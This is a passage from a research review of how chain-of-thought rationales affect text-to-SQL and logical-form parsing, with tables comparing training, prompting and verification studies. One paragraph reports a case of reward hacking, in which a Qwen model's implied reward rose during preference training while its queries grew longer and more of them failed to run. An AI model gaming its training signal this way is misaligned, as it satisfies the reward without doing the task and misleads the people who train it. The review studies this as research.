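Liu and colleagues trained ten open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on BIRD, once with queries alone and once with rationales before the queries. For the preference stage, they sampled outputs from each trained model, ran the queries, and paired a correct output with an incorrect one. These are average accuracies over the ten models on BIRD's development set:

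| Training | Greedy | Vote over 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, queries only | 58.8 | 60.2 |
| Supervised, with rationales | 59.0 | 62.1 |
| + DPO, queries only | 58.6 | 60.2 |
| + DPO, with rationales | 61.5 | 63.7 |

The first two rows closely match Jang and colleagues' results, with no real difference for a single output and a difference of about two points with voting. This agreement strengthens the finding somewhat because the models and rationales were different. However, the comparison slightly favors reasoning, since Liu and colleagues trained on 16 rationales per question but only one plain query.

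The studies differ at the DPO stage. All ten models improved with rationales, by 0.8 to 4.5 points, while six of the ten got worse without them. Liu and colleagues traced the problem in one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the training signal without doing the task better. Without rationales, the model's implied score for its own outputs kept rising while its queries grew 27% longer and the share that wouldn't run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. With rationales, that share fell from 7.6% to 5.1%.

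Several differences in design could explain the conflict.

| | Liu and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rationales | GPT-4o mini, with the reference query in view | The model itself |
| Questions covered | All | Those solved at least once in 16 attempts |
| Weights trained | All | A small added set (LoRA) |
| β | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Peak learning rate for DPO | 0.000001 or less | 0.0001 |
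| Data behind the Spider scores | Spider | BIRD |

The learning rate stands out because it differs by a factor of at least 100. LoRA normally calls for a higher rate, but this is a large gap for a method known to be sensitive. Liu and colleagues got gains of 4.2 to 4.5 points with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, so their result depends little on β within that range, but 0.3 lies outside it. Accuracy also fell much more on Spider, which the model had not trained on, than on BIRD, where it fell by 2.9 points.

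Settings can't fully explain the result, because the adaptive model went through the same procedure and improved. Many of its pairs compared a direct answer with a rationale, while the always-reasoning model had to learn from pairs of rationales, which may differ in only one decisive place. That model doesn't seem to have lost its ability to write SQL, since a vote over eight samples still reached 83.3% on Spider. Its outputs didn't get longer, so overlong rationales are an unlikely cause. Jang and colleagues don't report how many of its queries ran, which is the figure that would help most in finding out what went wrong.

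Liu and colleagues also tested few-shot prompting, with CoT, on models they had not trained. The table shows accuracy on BIRD with greedy decoding. The exemplars were random training questions, and for CoT, each model wrote the rationales for its own exemplars when given the answer.

| Model | CoT, no exemplars | Direct, three exemplars | CoT, three exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 15.6 | 23.1 | 18.9 |
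| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.8 | 47.6 | 43.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 52.9 | 55.3 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.1 | 55.3 | 53.0 |

Few-shot CoT always scored lower than direct prompting, by 2.3 to 4.5 points. The last two models have identical few-shot scores, which may be a copying error. The same kind of rationale that lowered accuracy in a prompt did not lower it on average after supervised training, and raised it after DPO. In the break-even condition, training presumably makes the steps more reliable but barely changes d.

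An experiment with worse rationales supports this reading. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rationales, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 40.9%, compared with 58.8% with queries alone. DPO then raised the score to 59.1%, so preference training seems to have undone most of the harm from the bad rationales.

### Which mistakes reasoning can fix

Difficulty levels are a crude guide to when reasoning helps, because a query can be hard for reasons that reasoning doesn't address. Liu and colleagues sorted the errors of their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by type and counted how many DPO corrected, with and without rationales. With rationales, it corrected 18 of 56 errors in joining tables, compared with 12 of 77 without. In a typical case, two tables connect only through a third, and spelling out that path helps the model avoid joining them directly on the wrong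 column. For invented names and other mismatches with the database, the correction rates were close, at 27% with rationales and 24% without. The counts are small, and the two models started with different errors, so only the larger differences are informative.

Other mistakes come from missing information, such as the airport codes that Codex and GPT-3.5 lacked. In *PV-SQL*, Tian and Zhang (2026) used GPT-4o to classify six models' failures on BIRD, and 88 of the 100 labels they checked by hand were correct. GPT-4o attributed 41.3% of the failures to a wrong assumption about the database, 24.8% to a misreading of the question, and 33.9% to faulty SQL despite a correct understanding. When the prompt doesn't show how the database stores a value, every rationale is likely to contain the same wrong step, so voting won't correct it.

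Tian and Zhang let the model inspect the database with up to five small queries before writing the final one, then checked the result against simple rules, such as requiring `DISTINCT` when the question asks for unique items. GPT-4o's accuracy on BIRD rose from 52.2% to 65.1%. That is several times the gain from rationales in the studies above, although the two steps also give the model several more calls.

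### Training models to reason about SQL

In *Think2SQL*, Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without reasoning and split the results by difficulty. They used Qwen 2.5 Coder models and 913 BIRD questions for supervised training, with rationales written by DeepSeek-R1. They also tried reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions, giving partial credit for results that contained some of the right columns and roughly the right number of rows. The prompt included only the tables that the reference query uses, so the models didn't have to find the relevant tables, which is one of the harder parts of the task. The table gives execution accuracy on BIRD.

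| Model and training | Simple | Medium | Challenging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 46.9 | 26.7 | 19.6 | 38.2 |
| 3B, supervised, queries only | 51.0 | 32.5 | 22.4 | 42.7 |
| 3B, supervised, with rationales | 53.1 | 36.6 | 30.1 | 46.0 |
| 3B, reinforcement learning | 57.4 | 40.3 | 33.6 | 50.0 |
| 7B, untrained | 54.8 | 38.8 | 29.4 | 47.6 |
| 7B, supervised, queries only | 53.7 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 44.3 |
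| 7B, supervised, with rationales | 57.3 | 40.0 | 29.4 | 49.4 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 48.2 | 38.5 | 56.1 |

Rationales beat plain queries at every difficulty level in both models. For the smaller model, the benefit grows with difficulty, from 2.1 points to 4.1 and then 7.7. For the larger model, it is largest at the middle level, at 9.0 points, and falls to 2.1 on challenging queries. There are only 143 challenging queries, so the gains of 7.7 and 2.1 points on them amount to 11 and three queries. The results suggest but don't establish that reasoning helps more on harder queries.

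Models with general training in reasoning scored lower on SQL than models without it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 46.5%, compared with 54.8% for an ordinary Llama of the same size. The gap was 6.6 points on simple queries, 9.8 on medium ones and 14.7 on challenging ones, so it was widest on the queries where reasoning should have been most useful. OpenAI's o3-mini also scored below GPT-4o, at 51.0% and 54.1%. Papicchio and colleagues conclude that the reasoning has to be specific to the task. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and reasoning that suits mathematics may have suited SQL poorly at the time.

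Reinforcement learning gave the best scores in the table, but all the models trained that way also wrote rationales, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the reasoning. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison across published systems, reporting 62.0% on BIRD with supervised training and up to 73.5% with rewards based on running the query.

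*SQL-Zero* (Pedrozo, Dollis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. One copy of a model invents SQL problems, another solves them, and the database checks the answers, so the training needs no human examples. Normally, 10% of the solver's reward is for writing a rationale of any kind. This training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on BIRD from 38.7% to 45.3%, but when Pedrozo and colleagues removed the rationale bonus, they found that it had brought no benefit at that size. They also put the 95% margin on a single BIRD score at 2.5 points, larger than several of the effects of reasoning in this literature.

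The quality of the training rationales may matter more than their presence. In *VCoT-SQL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning steps as well as the final query, rejecting rationales that mentioned the reference query or failed to discuss the tables and columns it uses. Training on about 9,000 examples that passed raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 59.8% to 65.4% on BIRD. A similar model trained on 2.5 million less strictly checked examples scored 63.9%, but the starting models differ, so the filter can't account for the whole difference. The VCoT-SQL model reasons clause by clause and chooses the tables last, after the columns and conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that this order caused fewer unnecessary joins. The CoT prompt that failed with Codex had the model choose the tables first.

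### How long a rationale should be

Each extra step in a rationale adds a chance of error, but with fewer steps each one has to do more, and a step that does too much fails more often. Together, these effects suggest that the best length is somewhere in between. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives this for reasoning modeled as a tree. When each point of the tree has few branches, extended reasoning only adds error. Above a certain number of branches, reasoning helps, and accuracy peaks at a single depth.

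Early experiments showed only gains from longer reasoning. *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) added up to six steps to the rationales in CoT exemplars and found that GPT-3.5's accuracy rose on every dataset. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that each question has a sharp token threshold, and the model succeeds only if its rationale exceeds it.

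Models trained to reason write much more, and their accuracy can fall when the reasoning gets too long. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with length, peaks and then declines, and that these models tend to write far too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several rationales for the same mathematics question. Choosing the shortest raised accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 points over a random choice, and choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), one model did best on a mathematics benchmark with the shortest of its ten attempts.

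These comparisons don't prove that length causes the errors, because a model that is struggling with a question will probably write more and would have failed anyway. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) offers better evidence. It cut each rationale off at the first point where the model would answer correctly, and models did better with this cutoff than with the full rationale, so some models reach the right answer and then change it. Nobody can use this cutoff as a stopping rule, because finding it requires knowing the correct answer. *Critical Thinking* (2025) adds that theory alone doesn't predict the decline, since a model could in principle keep confirming a correct answer indefinitely.

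Token count can also be a misleading measure of how much a model reasons. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* found that accuracy rose with the number of steps and fell with the number of tokens, because some rationales had few steps but a lot of second-guessing within each. Prompt designers who want shorter rationales should perhaps cut second-guessing before they cut steps.

Most of this work concerns mathematics, and the best length of reasoning for producing a logical form is unknown. DeepSeek-R1's rationales for BIRD give a rough idea of how much reasoning a strong model uses. Among the rationales that led to a correct query, three-quarters were under 509 tokens for simple questions, 861 for medium ones and 869 for challenging ones.

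## Whether reasoning helps write the formula or only work out its answer

A semantic parser doesn't have to work out the answer itself, because a database or logic solver runs the parse. If CoT helps mainly with carrying out calculations, it may not help semantic parsing much.

### Where CoT raises scores

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answering, in a total of 1,218 experiments. On average, CoT raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without it.

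Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets followed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, CoT helped mostly where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. For Llama 3.1 70B, about a tenth of the questions met this condition, but they accounted for 94% of the gain.

### Separating the plan from its execution

Sprague and colleagues then divided the work into two stages. In the planning stage, the model turns the question into a formal plan, either a Python program for mathematics or a set of logical formulas for logic problems. The execution stage works out the answer from that plan. These plans are logical forms, so the planning stage is semantic parsing.

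They compared five set-ups, all with exemplars. In two, the model writes no plan and answers either directly or with CoT. In the other three, the model writes a plan, then either answers at once, works through the plan step by step, or passes it to a Python interpreter or logic solver. The table gives accuracy averaged over Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini. GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers, and ContextHub contains logic problems in simple English.

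| Set-up | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub, deductive | ContextHub, abductive | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 26 | 8 | 44 | 44 | 62 |
| CoT | 83 | 38 | 61 | 51 | 63 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 28 | 10 | 53 | 51 | 61 |
| Plan, then CoT | 78 | 38 | 61 | 55 | 63 |
| Plan, then interpreter or solver | 81 | 60 | 84 | 70 | 59 |

On GSM8K, a correct-looking program barely helped a model that had to answer immediately, but working through the program step by step added 50 points. Running the program in an interpreter did no better than CoT on ordinary numbers but scored 22 points higher on large ones, where the arithmetic is harder. Sprague and colleagues conclude that CoT is a poor but universal approximation to a symbolic solver.

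The exception is FOLIO, where the solver came last, largely because 17% to 47% of the plans wouldn't run, depending on the model. Sprague and colleagues replaced the missing answers with random guesses. If a third of those guesses were right, the plans that did run gave the correct answer 62% to 77% of the time, above the CoT score for every model. This comparison is biased in the solver's favor, because the plans that ran probably belong to easier problems. But it still suggests that much of the difficulty on FOLIO lies in writing the formulas.

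### The inference to semantic parsing

These results invite an argument that CoT is of little use to a semantic parser:

1. CoT helps mainly by carrying out the steps of a solution.
2. In semantic parsing, a database or solver carries out those steps.
3. Writing the parse doesn't itself take steps that benefit from being written out.

The first premise is well supported for arithmetic and less so for logic. On the deductive ContextHub problems, writing formulas and then answering immediately gained an average of 9 points over direct answering, about half the gain from CoT. So formalizing a problem can help even when nothing executes the formulas. But the effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23% to 56%, while Mistral fell from 59% to 46%.

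The second premise holds whenever the parse runs. The third is the weakest, and the experiment doesn't test it. Testing it would require a sixth set-up, in which the model reasons in ordinary language, writes the plan, and passes it to the solver.

### A short sentence that needs inference first

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Divide and Translate*, give an example from a law school admission test. The puzzle assigns seven children to five lockers, and one of its conditions is "Juan must share a locker." The available vocabulary has a function `assigned`, which gives each child's locker, but nothing that means "share". GPT-4o wrote

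∃c (assigned(Juan) = assigned(c))

which means that some child has the same locker as Juan. This is always true, because c can be Juan. The correct formula is

∃c (c ≠ Juan ∧ assigned(c) = assigned(Juan))

Suppose Juan has locker 3 to himself. The first formula is true and the second is false, so a solver given the first would accept an arrangement the puzzle forbids. The first formula is well formed and runs without an error, so neither a grammar nor an error message would reveal the problem.

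To write the second formula, the model has to infer that sharing involves a second person, whom the sentence doesn't name. A rationale could state this inference about the sentence's meaning in one line. The solver can't make the inference because it isn't given the sentence.

Other sentences need different inferences. GPT-4o translated "Each building was owned by exactly one of the families" into a formula that means *at least* one. The translation guide in *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) has a rule for pronouns, under which "He is fluffy" becomes `Fluffy(Moriarty)` only after "he" is identified as Moriarty. In SQL, the model must infer a join that the question about flights to Aberdeen doesn't mention.

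The third premise is therefore false as a general claim, but it could still be roughly true in practice if models make such inferences just as well without writing them down.

### Reasoning between the sentence and the formula

In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) tested a set-up close to the missing one. Their baseline, the existing system LINC, prompts a model with eight exemplars that pair sentences with formulas, then passes the model's output to the prover Prover9. Their own version, NSCoT, adds a rationale between the sentences and formulas in each exemplar. OpenAI's o3 wrote the rationales and the researchers checked them. Both versions take a vote over ten outputs. The table shows accuracy on 204 FOLIO problems.

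| Model | Formulas directly, then prover | Rationale, formulas, then prover | CoT without a prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.9 | 53.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.3 | 66.7 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.1 | 71.1 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 68.1 | 70.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.4 | 63.2 | 77.5 |

The rationales helped all five models, by 5.6 points on average. If we treat the models as independent samples, the 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points. Since Prover9 does all the deduction in both versions, the gain must come from better formulas. The gain also grew slightly with the number of premises in a problem.

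On a smaller set of 81 FOLIO problems, however, the rationales lowered accuracy for three models, raised it for one and left one unchanged. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the way earlier researchers selected those problems explains the conflict, and they give more weight to the larger set. That seems reasonable, but the evidence on few-shot CoT for logical formulas still consists of one favorable result and one slightly unfavorable result.

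CoT without a prover still did best for every model. As in the tests by Sprague and colleagues, models on FOLIO lost more accuracy by translating the problem than they gained from a perfect solver.

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. In this system, a model writes a plan in ordinary language before it writes any code. The plan lists the people and things in the problem, the values each variable can take, and how each condition becomes a constraint. The model samples several plans and writes one program for each. The system repairs programs that fail, discards any that don't give exactly one answer, and takes a vote among the rest. With GPT-4o, it solved 78.0% of AR-LSAT, a set of law school admission puzzles, when answers could come only from the programs. The system of Ryu and colleagues scored 46.8% under the same condition.

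The written plan can't account for all of this, because sampling, discarding and voting also contribute. Discarding programs also depends on the multiple-choice format. For example, the faulty locker formula might let a solver accept two of the five options, which would reveal the error. A database question has no list of options, so this check isn't available.

### Translating growing fragments

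Ryu and colleagues' system, CLOVER, instead has the model translate a series of longer and longer fragments. Ryu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's translations became much less accurate as formulas became more complex. It could translate "The Sales division is toured on two consecutive days" but not the same sentence with "and on no other days" added.

CLOVER first has the model list the puzzle's vocabulary and conditions. It then handles each condition in four steps.

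1. **Logical dependency parsing.** The model divides the sentence into units, which are simple clauses that each describe a single fact, the conjunctions that join them, and the remaining words, which modify a unit or another modifier. One sentence can have several such analyses, and the model lists them.
2. **Accumulation.** Starting from the units, the model adds one piece at a time until it has rebuilt the sentence.
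3. **Translation.** The model translates the fragments in order, so that the last formula is the parse.
4. **Verification.** A solver compares the formulas that result from different analyses and samples.

One of the exemplars has the sentence "Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs."

| Fragment | Formula |
|---|---|
| Stacy repairs any type of machine | ∀m repairs(Stacy, m) |
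| Stacy does not repair any type of machine | ∀m ¬repairs(Stacy, m) |
| Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs | ∀m (repairs(Yolanda, m) → ¬repairs(Stacy, m)) |

This resembles least-to-most prompting, but the fragments follow the sentence's logic instead of its grammar. The second fragment establishes that "not … any" means "none", before the relative clause adds a condition.

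The simpler of two verification methods groups logically equivalent formulas and picks one from the largest group. This fails when the model repeats the same mistake. In the other method, the solver takes two formulas, φ₁ and φ₂, and searches for a situation in which φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ is true. The model then judges whether that situation fits the original sentence. CLOVER drops φ₂ if it fits and φ₁ if it doesn't, then repeats the test with the formulas swapped. For the two locker formulas, the solver would produce an arrangement in which Juan is alone. Recognizing that he isn't sharing is easier than spotting the missing c ≠ Juan.

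With GPT-4o, CLOVER beat Logic-LM, an earlier system that translates the whole problem at once, on all seven benchmarks. Accuracy rose most on AR-LSAT, from 42.4% to 62.8%, and on 240 hard ZebraLogic puzzles, from 45.4% to 75.4%. On FOLIO it rose by only 3.4 points. Both systems used a CoT answer when a program wouldn't run. Without this fallback, CLOVER scored 46.8% on AR-LSAT and Logic-LM 17.3%. More of CLOVER's programs ran (59.7% against 33.8%), and those that ran were right more often (78.3% against 51.3%), so the fragments seem to have improved both the form and the meaning of the formulas.

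ZebraLogic also shows how much execution matters. GPT-4o solved one of the 240 puzzles by itself, with or without CoT, and 109 with Logic-LM.

Ryu and colleagues tested translation and verification separately:

| Translation | Verification | AR-LSAT | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 53.3 | 45.4 |
| Direct, five samples | Largest group | 54.6 | 59.6 |
| Growing fragments | None | 55.0 | 70.0 |
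| Growing fragments | Largest group | 61.9 | 74.2 |
| Growing fragments | Test situations | 62.8 | 75.4 |

On ZebraLogic, using fragments alone gained 24.6 points, or 59 puzzles, which is strong evidence that intermediate steps can improve a formula. On AR-LSAT, fragments alone gained 1.7 points, about four questions, and they became useful only with verification. Direct translation already scored 10.9 points above Logic-LM on AR-LSAT, which is more than half of CLOVER's lead. Those 10.9 points probably come from settling the vocabulary first and translating one sentence at a time.

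Running CLOVER on a sample of AR-LSAT with GPT-4o mini cost 30 cents, compared with 8 cents for Logic-LM and 2 cents for ordinary CoT.

### Building the formula from the outside in

*NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) also builds the formula in stages, but in the opposite direction. At each stage, the model identifies only the outermost part of a sentence. For "All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine", this is "for all x". The model then rewrites the rest as a sentence about x and repeats the procedure until only simple statements remain. The result is a syntax tree, which an ordinary program converts into solver code. Because the model doesn't write the code, it can't misplace a bracket or forget to declare a variable.

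The method nearly eliminated invalid formulas from most of the 13 small and medium-sized models that Putra and colleagues tested, but it improved the formulas' meaning much less. Compared with grammar-constrained decoding, it raised average accuracy from 24% to 36% on FOLIO and from 13% to 37% on LogicNLI, a similar dataset. Both datasets have three possible answers, so random guessing would score 33%. The baseline seems weak, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 12% with it on FOLIO, while Raspanti and colleagues, who developed the method, had reported 36%. The strongest model, Gemma 2 27B, fell from 61% to 40% when it built the tree in stages.

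One likely reason is that NL2Logic translates each sentence separately. "John is the father of Alice" and "John is the parent of Alice" become two unrelated relations, so the solver can't derive the second from the first. The parser also mishandles hidden negation. Given "John is unable to walk", it sometimes extracts a "not", rewrites the rest as "John is not unable to walk", and repeats this forever. The paper's own illustration loses a hidden negation, translating "a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug" as `Student(Rina) ∧ Aware(Rina)`.

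Results were much better on ProofWriter, a dataset of computer-generated rules and facts. Average accuracy rose from 23% to 69% when Putra and colleagues used their parser inside Logic-LM. ProofWriter's sentences are regular enough to translate one at a time, while FOLIO's more often depend on context that this approach discards.

### The choice of formal language

A model that understands a sentence correctly must still write it in some notation, and models handle some notations better than others. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) tested seven models on translating the same problems into four formal languages, using eight styles of prompt. The problems came from ProofWriter and ProntoQA, another generated dataset. Average accuracy was 65.3% with standard first-order logic, 60.4% with the NLTK Python library's version of it, 53.9% with answer set programming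 (ASP), and 45.8% with Pyke, a language of if-then rules.

The first two languages express the same logic in different symbols, and the gap between them could be due to chance. The gap between first-order logic and Pyke is too large to be due to chance. Individual models varied far more. Llama 3.1 8B scored 52% with first-order logic and 7% with ASP, but a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did slightly better with ASP.

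Many mistakes were specific to a language. ASP has two kinds of negation, written `-` and `not`, and models combined them in invalid expressions such as `-not p1(wren)`. In Pyke, they left out line breaks. Beiser and colleagues suggest that the differences between languages reflect how often each one appears in the training data. If so, a rationale that explains the sentence in English won't help much, because the errors are in the formal syntax rather than the interpretation of the sentence.

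In the same experiment, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, averaged 83% over the four languages, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model of the same size, averaged 77%. R1 scored higher in three of the four. The standard error of each score is around 5 points, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning improved the formulas. R1 also needed far more tokens, and its accuracy with first-order logic fell from 85% to 21% when the limit was cut from 20,480 tokens to 2,048.

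### Checking formulas with a theorem prover

Most of these studies judge formulas by the answers they lead to, and a wrong formula can produce the right answer. A theorem prover can compare a formula with the reference formula directly. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if each follows from the other. The prover tests whether ψ follows from φ by looking for a contradiction in φ ∧ ¬ψ, then tests the other direction in the same way. Differences in variable names or clause order don't affect the result.

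Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025), in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, compared this test with a common score that measures how many clauses two formulas share. That overlap score is 0.5 for both of the following pairs. In the first, the reference describes a jumping event and the parse describes a high jumping event, so the reference follows from the parse but not the reverse. In the second, the reference makes x the eater and the parse makes x the thing eaten, so neither follows from the other.

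They tested three OpenAI models on 2,580 short descriptions of scenes, such as "There is no biker jumping in the air." They prompted the models with five random exemplars and asked for the formula without explanation. They instead trained T5-Base, a much smaller model, on 2,392 examples. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Exact match | Equivalent to the reference | Clause overlap | Malformed |
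|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 49.3 | 81.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.8 | 47.4 | 73.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 | 31.8 | 51.4 | 80.3 | 1.0 |
| T5-Base, trained | 67.4 | 68.9 | 88.0 | 0.7 |

Clause overlap makes all four models look much better than they are. Exact match underrates them, mostly the prompted models, because it rejects parses that are equivalent to the reference but written differently. This lowers the prompted models' scores by 16 to 20 points, but lowers the score of T5-Base, which had learned the dataset's way of writing formulas, by only 1.5. Comparing prompting methods by exact match could therefore penalize whichever prompt leads the model to depart more from the dataset's style.

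The prover can also misjudge a parse, because it compares the parse with the reference formula and not with the sentence. Funakura and colleagues produced the references automatically, and "Three boys are jumping in the leaves" became a formula about a single x that is both a boy and "three". A model that wrote a more accurate formula with three different boys would fail, as would a model that named a relation `loud` where the reference has `loudly`. Wrong names and the wrong number of quantifiers accounted for 82% of T5-Base's errors.

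GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o is well within the variation between sets of exemplars. Funakura and colleagues set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, so all three models were in effect parsing directly. We therefore can't tell from their scores how many failures a rationale would have prevented.

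## Whether exemplars still need worked steps

Wei and colleagues put reasoning steps into exemplars because the models of 2022 tended to give an answer at once. Many current models reason on request or by default, so the steps may have become unnecessary. The exemplars themselves might still matter, because a model can learn three different things from one:

- **The output format.** A CFQ parse begins with `SELECT`, puts its clauses in braces and contains no commentary.
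- **The vocabulary.** The phrase "executive producer" corresponds to the relation `executive_produced`.
- **A way of reasoning.** The model can introduce a variable for an unnamed person, then translate the question phrase by phrase.

An exemplar without worked steps shows the output format and vocabulary. Worked steps are needed to show how to reason, and they can also clarify the vocabulary by pairing each phrase of the input with its clause in the output.

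### Recent models on math problems

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether worked exemplars still help on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 high school competition problems. They used mostly open models from 2024, including Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. They therefore compared step-by-step reasoning with and without worked exemplars, and did not test direct prompting.

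The exemplars' apparent benefit on GSM8K was largely due to a scoring error. Common evaluation software takes the last number in the output as the answer, but the boxed number isn't always last. In one case a model correctly boxed 6 and the software recorded 12. When Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the box, the prompt without exemplars scored higher than all the others. They rescored only that prompt in the first test, but used the corrected script for every prompt in later tests.

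They also masked parts of the exemplars with "xxx" while still using the old script. Accuracy fell as they masked more, but exemplars that kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still did better than no exemplars. The benefit disappeared when they masked that phrase too, so the models had mostly been learning where to put the answer.

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report results that show how large this effect can be. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model worked exemplars from GSM8K, in which the final answer follows the mark `####`, and scored the outputs in two ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

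| Number of exemplars | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program looks for the mark | 3.0 | 14.7 | 52.8 | 72.9 | 81.1 |
| The model restates its final number | 86.9 | 85.8 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 84.5 |

The second row shows that the model could already solve most of the problems, since it scored 88.6% without any exemplars. The apparent 78-point gain from more exemplars in the first row came only from the model learning to write the mark. A text-to-SQL study could also mistake learning the output format for learning the task if its script looks for the query in only one place.

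Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight exemplars. With correct scoring, worked exemplars left accuracy unchanged or lowered it for most of the stronger models, and the few gains were tiny. Pushkin and colleagues found a larger loss with Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics. It scored 83.8% when the prompt contained only the problem, and at most 74.2% with worked exemplars from the dataset.

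Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, benefited from being prompted to reason, but a short instruction helped as much as worked exemplars. Its score rose from 67.3% to about 80% with worked exemplars, and to 81.4% when only "Let's think step by step" was added.

Worked exemplars did help weaker and older models. Cheng and colleagues found clear improvements for Llama 3.2 1B and for two older models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and the first Qwen. The much smaller but newer Qwen 2.5 1.5B did best without exemplars, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned the reasoning patterns that exemplars show, while older ones have to get them from the prompt.

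The usual exemplars may be too easy for strong models. To test this, Cheng and colleagues used solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max as exemplars. The R1 solutions include doubts and rechecks, and are so long that the prompts had room for at most four. These exemplars generally worked better than the usual ones, and in a few settings better than no exemplars. For example, six Qwen2.5-Max solutions helped the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on MATH. In most settings, though, the prompt without exemplars was at least as good.

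Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, seem to disagree. They used long rationales from three reasoning models as exemplars for four other models on four tasks. The long rationales led to higher accuracy than short handwritten ones in 45 of 48 cases. The instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, for instance, rose from 83.2% to as much as 89.5% on GSM8K. But this comparison doesn't include a prompt without exemplars. Both studies found that long rationales tend to beat short ones, but the short ones are a weak baseline if they lower a model's accuracy.

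### Corrupted and misleading exemplars

Cheng and colleagues also damaged the solutions in their exemplars by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. The Qwen 2.5 models scored about as well as before in most settings. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models ignore the exemplars and follow the instruction.

That conclusion is too strong. The damaged exemplars still contained their questions and the instruction to reason, and damaging the solutions can't remove a benefit if intact ones provide none. The paper's error counts also show that exemplars affect the output. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without exemplars and 182 with eight, but only 91 of these were on the same questions. The exemplars changed the outcome on about 14% of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly canceled out.

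Yang and colleagues tested rationales that were wrong but still readable, for example with plus and minus signs swapped. The errors made little difference with four or five exemplars, but with 40, accuracy fell by about half on GSM8K and on a set of questions about dates. Much of the apparent robustness to bad steps may therefore come from using few exemplars. This matters for parsing because prompts for large vocabularies need many exemplars. Drozdov and colleagues' main method used up to 47 on CFQ, and some rationales in their separate CoT prompt contain faulty steps.

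Even correct exemplars can do harm. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define the usefulness of exemplar i in a set D as

U(i) = R(D without i) − R(D)

where R is the error rate on new inputs. An exemplar is useful if adding it lowers the error rate, so it can be correct and still have negative usefulness. In one test, the prompt had 32 exemplars of film reviews labeled positive or negative. Qiu and colleagues replaced some reviews with negated versions, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", and updated the labels. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, sometimes below the score without exemplars. In logic problems they kept the reasoning steps and the answer but added irrelevant facts and reordered the premises, and accuracy could again fall substantially. The harm was greatest for smaller models and harder tasks.

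Similarly, Codex scored five points lower on Spider with direct prompting when all eight exemplars were extra hard. A worked exemplar may therefore lower accuracy because it differs too much from the new question, even if its steps are sound.

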